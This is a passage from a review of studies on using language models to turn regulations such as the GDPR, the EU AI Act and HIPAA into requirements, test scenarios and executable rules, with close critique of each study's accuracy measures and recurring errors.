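| Experts' requirements covered | 16 of 61 | 8 of 47 |

The paper reports an accuracy of 81.8% for access and 85.7% for portability, but both figures include partly correct requirements, some of which leave out part of the legal rule. Counting only the fully correct ones gives 64% and 36%. The last row matters more for anyone planning to build from such a list. It shows that the model covered about a quarter of the experts' requirements for access and a sixth of those for portability.

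Everything it covered came from the GDPR, mainly from the one article devoted to each right, even though the prompts also contained passages from the other sources. The omission has practical effects. Article 20 of the GDPR covers data that a person has "provided", which an engineer could take to mean only what the user typed in. The official guidelines also include data that the service observed, such as search history, location and heart rate readings from a wearable device. Software built on the engineer's reading would export too little.

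Abualhaija and colleagues attribute part of the gap to training data, which probably contain much more about access than about portability. The retrieval may also have contributed. It ran one general query on each source and passed on four passages of about 1,000 characters, a small part of a long guideline. When the team dropped retrieval and explicitly told GPT-4o to look beyond the GDPR, the model did use the guidelines for portability but covered only six of the 47 requirements.

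Nair and Anish graded their requirements differently, by comparing each one with the provision it came from. GPT-5 wrote 1,091 requirements for the GDPR and the AI Act, and the six engineers rated them from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 4.60 for the GDPR and 4.45 for the AI Act, but correctness averaged only 3.74 and 3.54. The high completeness scores mean that the requirements cover the text of their own provisions, but not necessarily exceptions in other articles.

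GPT-5 also wrote a plain-language explanation of each requirement, and the engineers rated the explanations above 4.9 for clarity. In a separate survey of 25 practitioners, the explanations raised people's confidence in acting on a requirement from 2.44 to 3.42 out of 5. That added confidence could be misplaced, because the requirements are less accurate than their clear explanations suggest, and the survey didn't test whether people could tell a correct requirement from an incorrect one. But participants reported a concern or ambiguity 59% of the time with the explanation and 40% without it, so the explanations may also help people find errors.

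### Extraction without human graders

*De Jure* (Guliani, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tries to extract rules without expert labels, which are expensive. One model extracts the rules from each section of a law. A second model, Cohere's Compass, scores the result on 19 criteria in three stages, covering citations and dates, then definitions, then the rules themselves. If the average at any stage is below 90%, the first model receives the scores and criticisms and tries again, up to three times. The program keeps the attempt with the highest score.

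The final averages ranged from 4.71 to 4.85 out of 5 on the US Investment Advisers Act, the US health privacy rules known as HIPAA, and the AI Act. The team argues that Compass is a discerning grader because it gave lower scores to the less regularly structured laws and failed some poor extractions. This shows that the scores respond to quality, but not that a score of 4.7 means an extraction is nearly right. The program also selects its output using the same score it reports, so the score can rise without the extraction getting closer to the law. *De Jure* does not compare its grader's scores with human ratings. Nair and Anish made that comparison before using GPT-5.4 as a grader in one experiment, and found correlations of 0.77 to 0.85.

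Its own worked example suggests why one is needed. A section of the HIPAA rules requires health organisations and their contractors to protect electronic patient data. It lets them choose any measures that reasonably achieve this, but they must consider their size, technical infrastructure and costs. The first extraction was "Covered entities must implement security measures", and Compass scored it 55%. The repaired version added the contractors and the list of factors, and passed with 90%. But it still combines a duty to protect data, a freedom to choose the means and a duty to weigh certain factors into a single "must". It also lists size and cost as conditions, which could be read as meaning that a small clinic has no duty.

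A second test used 100 HIPAA questions. A model compared answers based on these rules with answers based on an earlier system's rules. It picked the answers based on the new rules in 74% of comparisons when the answering model received one rule, and in 84% when it received ten. These results are reasonable evidence of an improvement over the earlier system, but little evidence of how many of the rules are faithful to the law.

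### What "accuracy" means in each study

| Study | An output counts as good if | Who judges | Are missed duties counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koniaris and colleagues | it matches the label on the sentence | People, with help from a model | Yes, for reporting duties |
| Dal Pont and colleagues | both graders accept the field | Legal experts | No |
| Abualhaija and colleagues | it is at least partly correct | A legal expert | Yes, against the experts' list |
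| Nair and Anish | it reflects the source provision | Engineers without legal training | Yes, against the engineers' labels |
| Guliani and colleagues | it scores well on 19 criteria | A model | Only through the judge's completeness score |

The figures can't be ranked against each other, but the recall results suggest going through the law provision by provision. Models that were asked about each sentence or provision in turn missed few duties, while GPT-4o, which was asked for the whole list in one broad request, missed most of them. Part of that gap is due to the models, since GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o, and part to the experts' use of sources beyond the regulation. Even so, checking each provision takes little effort and leaves a record of what the model rejected, which a reviewer can sample to estimate how many duties are missing. Stronger models than these are now available and would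 probably score higher, but a team would still need that sample to estimate its own recall.

### Errors that recur

The studies give examples of errors more often than counts, so it isn't clear which are the most common. Four types come up repeatedly.

Merged duties, like those in the HIPAA example, are hard to test because a system can satisfy one part and fail another. The merging often starts in the law itself. One sentence in an EU farming regulation requires both a notification to the Commission and a publication, which are separate duties with different recipients. Nair and Anish tell the model to put exactly one system behaviour in each requirement. A reviewer can check this by comparing the number of actions in the provision with the number of requirements.

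Conditions tend to get lost when a regulation states them by cross-reference. From article 28(3) of the GDPR, GPT-5 derived "The system shall respect the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4". This copies the text accurately, but nobody can build or test it. Those paragraphs require a company that processes data on another's behalf to get written authorisation before hiring a subcontractor, and to pass on the same data protection duties. Asked to list each provision's cross-references, GPT-5 missed 16% of those in the GDPR and 13% in the AI Act, including a plain reference to "paragraphs 1 and 2". A simple text search would have caught that one, so it makes sense to have ordinary software find the cross-references and the model read what the software finds.

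An exception is easiest to lose when it is in a separate paragraph from the rule. Nair and Anish illustrate the right to erasure with a requirement to delete a person's data "upon an approved erasure request". The exceptions come two paragraphs later, in article 17(3), and cover data that the organisation must keep by law, among other things. The requirement reflects them only in the word "approved", so a tester can't tell from it which requests the system should refuse. Software can flag many such cases by searching the whole article for phrases such as "unless", "except" and "shall not apply" and, if it finds any, listing every requirement from that article whose exception field is empty.

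Mistaking whom a provision binds can turn a rule for governments into a rule for software. Article 1(3) of the GDPR protects the free movement of personal data within the EU. GPT-5 turned it into a requirement that the system shall not restrict or prohibit such movement. Taken literally, this would stop a company from choosing to keep its customers' data in one country, which the GDPR allows. Experts can make the same kind of mistake, particularly when a provision doesn't name the responsible party. Under article 14 of the AI Act, human oversight measures "shall be commensurate with the risks". Dal Pont and colleagues present this as a duty of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. However, the same paragraph requires the provider to build the measures in or identify them for the deployer to carry out, so a provider who relied on Dal Pont and colleagues' reading would leave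 out work that the Act assigns to it.

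## Writing test scenarios and executable rules

The duty to notify about a wind turbine is still text after a model sorts it into fields. To apply the duty, a program needs data: the rotor diameter in metres, the dates of the notice and of the start, and a yes-or-no answer on whether chapter 3 requires a permit. An engineer also has to decide what the program returns and, for a test, connect the program to the system being tested. Part of the duty can be lost at each of these steps, and how much is lost depends partly on the format.

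### What each format can express

Given-When-Then scenarios are usually written in Gherkin. Programmers write a short piece of code for each line of a scenario, and a testing tool runs the scenario against the real system. People who can't program can still read and correct the scenarios. But a set of scenarios doesn't specify what should happen in a case nobody thought of. A decision table can avoid that gap, but it doesn't account for any fact that isn't among its inputs.

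Exceptions are harder to encode, because a formula like the one for the turbine duty has to list every exception inside the rule, whereas legislators tend to state a general rule and put the exceptions somewhere else. Standard deontic logic, which adds symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic, also handles exceptions awkwardly, as Kaewsawee et al. (2026) note in *PolicyKG*. The usual remedy is defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another. An encoding in this logic consists of facts, rules and a ranking of the rules, according to *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026). A strict rule always holds when its conditions are met. A defeasible rule does too, unless a conflicting rule also applies, in which case the defeasible rule holds only if it ranks higher.

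Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, take an example from the Australian code on telephone and internet services. A supplier may close a complaint only if the consumer consents or if the supplier has followed certain other clauses. The prohibition and the consent exception look like this:

```
complaint(X) => [O] -closeComplaint(X)
complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) => [P] closeComplaint(X)
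```

Here `[O]` marks an obligation, `[P]` marks a permission, and the minus sign means "not". When the consumer consents, both rules apply and contradict each other. Permission to close the complaint follows only if the encoder has ranked it above the prohibition. Without a ranking, neither conclusion follows.

Catala, a programming language designed for law, also builds general rules and exceptions into its syntax. *Closing the Loop* (2026) extends the language to cover obligations and permissions. It reports that an encoding in Catala helped expose a bug in the software that France's family-benefits agency uses.

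| Format | What it expresses well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Given-When-Then scenario | One kind of case and its expected result | The general rule, and any case without a scenario |
| IF-THEN requirement with a fixed vocabulary | Thresholds and combinations of known facts | References to other provisions, open-ended exceptions |
| Decision table | Every combination of a fixed set of inputs | Any fact that is not an input |
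| Defeasible deontic logic | Duties, permissions and which rule prevails | Arithmetic, so a deadline becomes a yes-or-no term |
| Catala | Calculations, and general rules with exceptions | The difference between a duty and a permission, unless someone extends the language |
| Python objects describing a law | Which rule refers to or limits which other rule | Whether a condition is met in a real case |
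| Code that separates applicability, compliance and effect | Whether somebody broke a provision | The facts, which a person or model must supply |

### Test scenarios for food safety

In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B write Gherkin scenarios for 30 provisions of Canadian food-safety law. The prompt contained the provision and a short glossary. Ten students with training in software testing each rated 12 of the 60 results, so each result got two ratings.

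| Criterion | Top rating | Top two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the provision | 75% | 95% |
| Complete | 75% | 94% |
| Clear | 90% | 100% |
| One purpose per scenario | 82% | 93% |
| Saves time | 68% | 92% |

The two models' ratings did not differ reliably. The high figures in the right-hand column include results rated "mostly complete", meaning the student saw a minor omission. Students noticed something missing in a quarter of all assessments, and they may have missed other omissions because they had no reference encoding to compare with. The time savings are estimates, because nobody timed the work.

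The students' comments are more informative than the ratings. In 64 of the 105 comments, students pointed out a possible problem. They reported that a whole requirement was missing in eight comments, a clause in 13, and a variant, such as a type of meat, in four. Another 16 comments were about content that isn't in the law.

One provision requires inspectors to determine the quantity of a packaged liquid assuming it is at 20 °C. The generated scenarios had the inspector bring the liquid to 20 °C, and made the system display a warning and refuse any measurement at another temperature. Both students who reviewed the scenarios objected to the warning, and one added that the sensible approach is to measure the liquid at its current temperature and calculate its volume at 20 °C.

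A scenario generated from a labelling rule had a subtler error. If the label of a food made abroad names the responsible person in Canada, the words "Imported by" or "Imported for" must precede the name in English and French, unless the label shows the food's origin. The scenario required the label to show the name and address, which this provision doesn't, and omitted the bilingual wording, which is the provision's purpose.

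Omissions can also go unnoticed in results that look good. Another provision limits dried whole egg to 5% water, limits bacteria in all egg products, and requires them all to meet a standard set out in a different regulation. Both models wrote tests for the water and bacteria limits, but neither wrote one for the other standard. Claude mentioned that standard in the introductory text, which a testing tool doesn't run. Hassani and colleagues present Claude's version as good practice because each scenario has a single purpose. They also consider omissions the most dangerous errors, because software that lacks a required check can still pass every test.

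### Generating compliance tests from models' knowledge of a field

An experienced tester of stock-trading software knows which details a trading rule usually depends on, such as the type of security, the quantity and the trading session. Xue, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements*, try to extract this unwritten knowledge from language models before translating any individual rule.

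GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each read trading rules and some existing test cases, then propose a vocabulary of about 15 elements, a grammar for IF-THEN requirements and a list of conditions that make a requirement testable. The method keeps the vocabulary elements that at least two models proposed and groups the rest under "Others". For the grammar and the testability conditions, it keeps everything any model proposed, because an omission there would do more damage. A model then translates each rule into the grammar, software checks the syntax, and the model corrects the errors. An existing program then generates the test cases, including values on and around each threshold.

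The team used the rules of six stock exchanges and compared the output with test cases that the industry already uses:

| Who wrote the tests | Precision | Recall | Business scenarios covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92% | 96% | 87% |
| The new method | 91% | 93% | 87% |
| The same models, asked directly | 16% | 38% | 36% |

The method took 2.5 hours, including expert review, while the experts took 5.7 hours. It did about as well on traffic rules (an F1 score of 92.7%) and on standards for connecting power plants to the grid (94.3%).

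Part of the method's large lead over direct prompting probably comes from wording and level of detail. The method takes some of its vocabulary from existing test cases, so its output can match the industry's tests in both. Xue and colleagues couldn't run the generated tests because they had no access to the financial firms' software. The scores therefore show how closely the tests resemble those in use, and only indirectly whether they would catch a violation.

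The method also has trouble with exceptions. A testable requirement may not refer to another article or contain a phrase such as "unless otherwise specified". The model rewrites requirements that break these conditions where it can, and an expert reviews the rest. But the prompt for translating rules includes a worked example in which a bond trading rule begins "Unless otherwise specified by the exchange", and none of the seven requirements derived from it mentions this exception.

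Another published example has a logical fault. A New York Stock Exchange rule defines a block of securities as at least 10,000 shares or stock with a market value of at least $200,000. The IF-THEN version joins several conditions with AND, then adds "OR Price = $200,000 or more" without brackets. If AND is evaluated before OR, as is usual, any order with a price of $200,000 or more would succeed, whether or not it was a block trade. A syntax checker accepts the IF-THEN version because it is well formed.

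### Official decision models as a benchmark

Governments already use executable rules. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New South Wales translated a regulation on community gaming into code in 2020, and the state's consumer agency used that code to build a compliance tool. But encoding rules by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports from large projects that an experienced coder encodes four or five pages a day.

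Graus took 95 official decision models from the Dutch environmental portal to compare with a language model's attempts. Each is a network in which the answers to input questions feed decision tables, whose results feed further tables until the last one gives the outcome. The models average 29 nodes and 66 rules, but about 90% of the rules have only one condition.

GPT-5.1 received the relevant articles and one official model for another activity as an example. In some runs it also received labels for who does what to whom in the text, which a smaller Dutch model had generated. In others it received the inputs and possible outputs of the official model, or both additions. Graus turned off GPT-5.1's reasoning mode so that intermediate steps wouldn't interfere with the output format. Five runs for each of the 95 models under each of the four conditions gave 1,900 attempts. This is how closely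 their structure resembled the official models, on a scale where 1 is the same structure:

| What GPT-5.1 received | Models that determine the legal regime | Models that check a submission |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 0.315 | 0.356 |
| Text and labels | 0.320 | 0.430 |
| Text, inputs and outputs | 0.433 | 0.549 |
| Text, labels, inputs and outputs | 0.432 | 0.551 |

Specifying the inputs and outputs raised similarity by 37% for the first group and 54% for the second. The labels made no further difference to structure once GPT-5.1 had that specification.

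Graus then ran the generated and official models on the same inputs. This was possible only where the inputs were fixed in advance, and then only for 58 of the 95 models, which gave 13,080 test cases. On average, a generated model gave the official answer in 51% of its cases, or 53% with the labels. The average was about 60% for models that check submissions and just over 40% for those that determine the legal regime.

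The similarity score compares the shortest paths between inputs, tables and outputs, but not the contents of the tables, which determine most of the outcome. Two networks that differ only in whether a table tests for a rotor of more than 2 m or at most 2 m get a perfect similarity score but give opposite results. GPT-5.1's version of the model that checks notices about wind-turbine noise scored 0.85 for structure but gave the official yes-or-no answer in only 30% of cases, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

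A generated model can also score low for structure and still give the right answers, because official models contain many steps that don't affect the result. About half of their nodes just pass a value along, a convention that records the stages of processing. GPT-5.1 left out nearly all of these. Its model for alarm systems had two decision nodes instead of nine and scored only 0.37 for structure, but it gave the right answer every time.

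The 51 to 53% agreement is not a simple error rate either. In 17 of the 24 regime models that Graus could test, one input is a placeholder that is always "false", a value no one could infer from the law. Without these models, agreement in this group rises to 57%, though only seven models remain. The tests also weight every combination of inputs equally, including those that rarely or never occur, which can make a bad encoding look good. In the turbine rule, only one of the sixteen combinations creates a duty to notify, so a program that always answered "no duty" would be right 94% of the time while missing the only case where the duty applies.

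In the best of five runs, 19 of the 58 models matched the official one completely and 29 matched in at least 90% of cases. So GPT-5.1 could often do the task, but a team encoding a new law couldn't pick out the best run without already having the right answers. Few areas of law have official encodings to check against, although Bae mentions that tax programs can be compared with independently prepared returns.

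The fixed inputs also revealed part of the solution. A question about whether a turbine belongs to a farm of three or more shows that the number matters. Graus argues that a legal expert would have to list the relevant facts anyway. That seems right, but then the expert finds many of the conditions and exceptions, and the model mainly combines them. Long sentences and cross-references made even combining them harder. For regime models, average similarity fell from 0.60 where the text had at most four cross-references to 0.37 where it had nine or more.

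### Rules in defeasible deontic logic

Horner and colleagues tested several models from 2024 and 2025 on the complaint-handling rules of the Australian code. The models received one short piece of text at a time, with step-by-step instructions and three examples. The team compared the results with an expert encoding of 52 rules.

OpenAI's o3 wrote 57 rules. Of the experts' 52 rules, 44 matched one of o3's in their conclusion, but only 36 (69%) also matched in their conditions. So o3 usually identified what a supplier must or may do, but was more often wrong about when that applies. Every model labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly in the final experiments. An older system with hand-written parsing rules achieved roughly similar results on the same code, though the two teams counted rules differently.

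Some of the mismatches were not errors. The code gives consumers a right to an explanation if they are unhappy with the timeframe or ask for urgent treatment. The expert encoding leaves out the request for urgent treatment, so models that included it lost points.

Inconsistent names are a more serious problem. The expert encoding always uses `resolvable15Days` for whether a supplier can resolve a complaint within 15 days. The models wrote `resolveIn15Days` in one rule and `resolvedBy15Days` in another. A person can see that these probably mean the same thing, but a logic program treats them as unrelated facts. Cross-references failed in the same way. One rule allows a supplier to close a complaint after complying with clause 8.2.1(c). The models created a suitable term for this, but no rule for clause 8.2.1(c) established it, so the permission could never take effect.

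The team left out rule rankings because the text rarely needed them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether models can encode which rule prevails when two conflict, although the ability to express this is the main reason to choose defeasible logic.

There is still a good case for letting a model write the rules and a logic program draw the conclusions. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested were inconsistent in basic steps, such as inferring that an obligatory action is permitted, and had particular difficulty with negation.

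### Python that describes a law

Singhal and Breaux (2025) had a more modest goal in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*. They used GPT-4o to turn paragraphs of US state data breach laws into Python objects for rules, definitions, exemptions and references. Under Maryland's law, for example, a company may delay telling people about a breach if a law enforcement agency determines that the notice would impede a criminal investigation. The Python version records this permission, its condition, and the duty it is an exception to.

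The condition remains quoted text, so although Python can run the code and show how the provisions relate, it can't determine whether a given company may delay its notice. The study's tests therefore check whether the objects match a hand-written version, not whether the code makes the right decision.

GPT-4o passed 89.4% of the tests on 182 new paragraphs, but it got only 40% of the paragraphs completely right on the first try and 62% in at least one of three tries. The test pass rate overstates how much of its output was usable because many tests concern something the paragraph doesn't contain, which makes them easy to pass. For exemptions, overall accuracy was 86%, but only 37.5% of the exemptions GPT-4o marked were real, and it found only 37.5% of the real ones. Definitions were nearly perfect, but the representation was least reliable for references and the links between rules, which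 are the relations it is meant to preserve.

### Code that checks compliance

*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to turn regulation into a program that checks real cases for violations. For each provision, GPT-5 writes an applicability condition, which determines whether the provision covers the case; a compliance condition, which determines whether the party did what the provision requires; and an effect, which changes how other provisions apply. For instance, an exception in one article of the Korean data protection law can switch off the consent requirement in another part of the same article. The program reports a violation only if a provision applies and the party failed to comply. Without separate conditions for these, a program could wrongly report a violation by someone who had no duty to comply.

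A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, supplies the facts the code needs by answering a checklist of questions from a description of the case. Following the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, the system splits each question into who, what, when and where. In one Korean case, an agency passed 170 million facial images to outside companies in June 2020 but disclosed this only in October 2021. A model that judged the case directly noted the disclosure and found the agency compliant. A checklist question about whether the agency had disclosed the arrangement in June 2020 exposed the violation.

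The team tested the system on cases under three laws. The Korean ones were 406 published decisions by the data protection authority. These are the F1 scores for finding the violated articles:

| Law | Qwen asked directly | Best other encoding | Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 46% | 88% | 91% |
| GDPR | 44% | 58% | 61% |
| Korean data protection law | 29% | 43% | 55% |

On the Korean cases, Code-as-Auditor found 80% of the violations. Together with the F1 score, this implies a precision of about 42%, so more than half of the violations it reported were false alarms. When asked directly, Qwen found 87.5% of the violations, but its precision was only about 18%.

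Most of these gains are measured against a small, fairly old model. On a set of questions about US telemarketing rules, the system scored 92.0%, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5 without the encoding. On US tax law, the figures were 82.7% and 78.8%. The encoding brought a small model slightly above a much stronger one, which is useful to a company that can't send its case files to an outside provider. The encoding also leaves a record of which condition decided the case.

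When the case description lacks a fact, the system assumes there was no violation. Kim and colleagues justify this by the burden of proof, but the assumption is better suited to an authority that has to prove its case than to an internal audit. The GDPR, for example, requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its main principles, so a missing record may itself be a problem. The system does list the unanswered questions for a reviewer.

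### Which design choices helped

| Study | Models that wrote the output | What helped | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and Breaux | GPT-4o | Defining the Python classes in advance | Paragraphs right within three tries rose from 42% to 62% |
| Horner and colleagues | GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | One round of further training for GPT-4o | Experts' rules fully matched rose from 62% to 69% |
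| Xue and colleagues | GPT-5, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 | A fixed vocabulary and grammar | F1 fell by 66.5% without them |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5 | A loop that finds and repairs errors | No working code without it |
| Graus | GPT-5.1, reasoning off | Fixed inputs and outputs | Structural similarity rose by 37 to 54% |

The evidence most consistently supports a fixed interface, meaning a set list of inputs, outputs or terms. It prevents the naming problem in the Australian rules, where each rule made sense alone but didn't connect to the others. But the list has to be good. When Horner and colleagues gave the models the terms used for earlier paragraphs, the models reused them more often but in the wrong places, and invented more content. The lists that helped came from official models, the researchers, or agreement among several models.

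Constraining the format also helps, and code seems to work better than a looser structure. Singhal and Breaux got 62% of paragraphs right within three tries with Python objects and 31% with an ordinary list of fields and values, although the prompt for the list also contained fewer examples. However, a model may drop whatever the format can't express, as with the exception in the bond-trading rule.

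Repair loops fix the errors that a checker can detect. In Code-as-Auditor, a verifier scores each piece of code on five criteria and returns its criticisms, for up to ten rounds. Extending the loop to 14 rounds lowered the F1 score by 1.5 points for the AI Act, 12.7 for the GDPR and 16.3 for the Korean law. Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra rounds made the code too rigidly deductive for real cases. They also acknowledge that the loop shows only that the code is well formed, not that it keeps the meaning of the law.

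All the models that wrote the tests and rules in these studies are more than a year old. The newest, GPT-5.1, came out in November 2025, and GPT-4o in May 2024. Vernie and Grabmair have since had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, encode EU provisions to compare the decisions that different encodings give. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes with syntax and names, and Graus's results might improve just from turning on the reasoning mode. A better model would help less where the input list lacks a relevant fact or the format has no place for an exception.

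## Vague terms and competing readings

Two encodings of the same provision can differ without either containing a mistake. Legal texts often leave open how their conditions combine or what their terms cover, but a program has to be specific, so whoever writes it must choose an interpretation. Trained people also choose differently, which makes it harder to determine what a model's encoding should match.

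### How far trained coders agree

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, compared the work of three legally trained research assistants who already had experience of an encoding project. In the first week, each worked alone on sections of the Australian Copyright Act about fair dealing, which lets people use a work without permission for purposes such as research, criticism or news reporting. At the start of the second week they spent two hours agreeing on names for key terms, then encoded other sections of the Act alone. This is the average overlap between two coders:

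| | Week 1, no shared vocabulary | Week 2, shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules | 0% | 1.01% |
| Terms, after manual clean-up | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after manual clean-up | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The paper's introduction reports a rise in shared rules from 4.27% to 57.64%, but the results show that these figures are for shared terms. Almost no rules matched until the researchers harmonised names, tenses and rule structures by hand.

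These figures exaggerate the legal disagreement because the comparison looked for matching text. One coder can write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two, with the same effect. The figures are also a weak measure of how much the meeting helped, since there were only three coders and they encoded different sections each week.

Some of the differences do affect the legal meaning. Section 40 of the Act covers fair dealing for "research or study". One coder made this a single term, while another wrote eight terms that separate research from study and lecturing from teaching. An Australian court has considered "research" and "study" separately, so the single term loses a distinction that could affect a case. The same section lists five matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider when judging whether a use is fair. One coder wrote them as plain facts instead of obligations.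 In the published encodings, only one coder included all five, and the other two left out how much of the work was copied. Witt and colleagues don't comment on this omission, which looks like an error rather than a different reading.

Training can make coders agree much more often. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), eight students in Dhaka learned a step-by-step method and encoded parts of the same Act in two groups of four. When the researchers monitored the work, 86.7% of the two groups' rules matched, compared with 18.05% when the groups worked unmonitored on other sections. If rules with the same meaning but different wording also count as matches, the figures rise to about 97% and 37.5%. Some of the remaining differences arose because students misunderstood the provisions. The monitoring researchers may also have steered both groups towards one reading,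 and agreement between coders does not show that their reading is correct.

### Comparing encodings by the cases they decide

Vernie and Grabmair developed a method that shows whether two encodings would decide a case differently, which comparing their text doesn't show. They applied it to nine models' encodings of ten EU provisions. They chose provisions with nested conditions and a yes-or-no consequence, such as whether a company may process personal data or whether a contract term is unfair.

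They explain the method with an invented rule. A company may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It must delete the data if "(a)" the retention period has expired; "(b)" the person has requested erasure. The rule has neither "and" nor "or" between the two grounds. Let *B* stand for "a legal basis exists", *P* for "the period has expired" and *E* for "the person has requested erasure". An encoder who reads "or" allows the company to keep the data if

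*B* ∧ ¬(*P* ∨ *E*)

where ∨ means "or". An encoder who reads "and" allows it if

*B* ∧ ¬(*P* ∧ *E*)

The two encodings disagree exactly when *B* ∧ (*P* ⊕ *E*) is true, where ⊕ means "one but not both". A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, finds the two smallest patterns of disagreement: an expired period without a request, and a request before the period expires. A language model then turns each pattern into a story that a lawyer can judge. In one, a hospital's retention period for a patient's records expired last month, and the patient hasn't asked for erasure. The "or" encoding requires the hospital to delete the records, and the "and" encoding lets it keep them.

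Real encodings rarely use the same inputs, so Claude Opus 4.6 first grouped the conditions that express the same concept. The solver then compared each pair of encodings only down to the most detailed concepts they share. Coverage is the geometric mean of the shares of each encoding's nodes that this comparison includes. In the invented example, the comparison includes all five nodes of the "or" encoding and five of the seven nodes of the "and" encoding. The other two are ways of making an erasure request, which only the "and" encoding lists. The pair's coverage is √(1 × 5/7), or about 0.85.

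Ninety encodings gave 360 pairs. About nine in ten pairs with coverage below 0.4 came out as equivalent, mostly because so little was left to compare. Vernie and Grabmair therefore concentrated on the 304 pairs with coverage of at least 0.4. About half of these were equivalent. The rest disagreed on at least one pattern of facts, and some disagreed on thousands, up to 58,283.

Structural overlap barely predicted how much two encodings disagreed. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of disagreements was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship, and only 42% of pairs in the top quarter for coverage were equivalent. Graus found the same gap between structure and outcome when comparing models with official Dutch encodings. A reviewer who sees that two encodings have similar structures therefore learns little about whether they produce the same outcomes.

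The number of patterns does not measure practical importance, because a pair of encodings could disagree on thousands of combinations that never occur, or on a single one that occurs every day. Disagreement does not measure quality either. Encodings by Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with those of other models in 71% of pairs, and encodings by Qwen 3.5 in only 32%, but a model whose encodings were more faithful to the law than all the others would also have a high rate of disagreement.

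The method probably understates how differently two encodings would work in practice. The models had instructions not to break down general legal concepts, so a term such as "good faith" can appear as one yes-or-no input. The solver gives both encodings the same answer for that input, so it finds only differences in how they combine conditions. Two people using equivalent encodings could still reach opposite results if they disagree about what good faith requires.

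### A contested exception and a plain error

Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, sexual orientation or certain other traits. In the wording the models received, the ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". That last phrase could create a separate exception for the police or belong to the exception for lawfully acquired data.

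The solver found a case whose outcome depends on this. A fictional company, SecureBio, sells police forces a system that infers people's race from the geometry of their faces. Nobody uses it to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. Eight of the nine encodings split evenly on whether the Act bans the system, and the ninth, by DeepSeek-V3.2, didn't contain the choice at issue.

| Result | Encodings by | How they treat law enforcement |
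|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7, Mistral Large 3 | Exempt only if the data were also lawfully acquired |
| Not prohibited | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Qwen 3.5 | Exempt in its own right |

Two encodings can differ only in one logical operator. Gemini's lifts the ban if either condition of the exception holds, while Claude's lifts it only if both do. That operator determines whether a company like SecureBio may sell its product in the EU.

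People also disagree about the exception. According to Vernie and Grabmair, who take no position themselves, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while the civil-society organisation AlgorithmWatch argues that the wording supports a narrower reading. This dispute doesn't exactly match the split between the models. Neither position, at least as Vernie and Grabmair summarise it, clearly supports the four encodings that allow SecureBio's system. If there is one exception, for handling lawfully acquired data, and police work is only an example of it, the system seems to fall outside it. A narrower exception would hardly help the company either.

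The other published case concerns the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, which protects consumers from terms they had no chance to negotiate. Under article 3(2), a term always counts as not individually negotiated if the supplier drafted it in advance and the consumer could not influence it. A supplier who claims that a standard term was negotiated has to prove it.

In the test case, a gym manager improvises a clause at sign-up that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The customer can't change it, and the gym can't prove that anyone negotiated it. Kimi K2.5's encoding treats a term as not negotiated only if the supplier both drafted it in advance and fails to prove negotiation. The clause was improvised, so Kimi's encoding classifies it as fair. The encodings by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 require only one of these conditions, so they classify it as unfair. Vernie and Grabmair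 agree with the second reading, because the rule on proof is a procedural protection for consumers, not an extra condition for them to meet.

Kimi's version is an encoding error that no lawyer would defend as an alternative reading. But the solver reports it in the same form as the dispute about the police, so a lawyer has to tell them apart. The number of models on each side doesn't settle which is which. Even the encodings with the right result may be right for the wrong reason, since the directive places the burden of proof on suppliers who claim to have negotiated a *standard* term, and Maria's clause wasn't a standard term.

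The case also shows that the solver can't flag an error that both encodings share. GLM and Kimi both treat drafting in advance as part of the definition of "not individually negotiated". In the directive, it is only one situation in which a term always counts as not individually negotiated, and a term can also qualify in other ways.

Each model received only the text of one article, without the definitions elsewhere in the law, the recitals that explain its purpose, official guidelines or court decisions. A lawyer would consult all of these, and models that had them might disagree less. Each model encoded each provision only once, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement would also appear if the same model encoded a provision twice. Experts did not check whether Claude matched the concepts correctly or whether the stories reflect the solver's patterns.

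### Ways to handle a vague term

When a provision contains a vague term such as "reasonable", the safest option is to use a definition from someone with the authority to set one. Under Chinese criminal law, for example, the sentence for selling drugs depends partly on whether the quantity was "relatively large". The Supreme People's Court has defined this as more than 20 but less than 100 grams for drugs such as MDMA. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) turns that range into a condition a solver can check. In its example, a man handed over 10 grams, which falls below the range.

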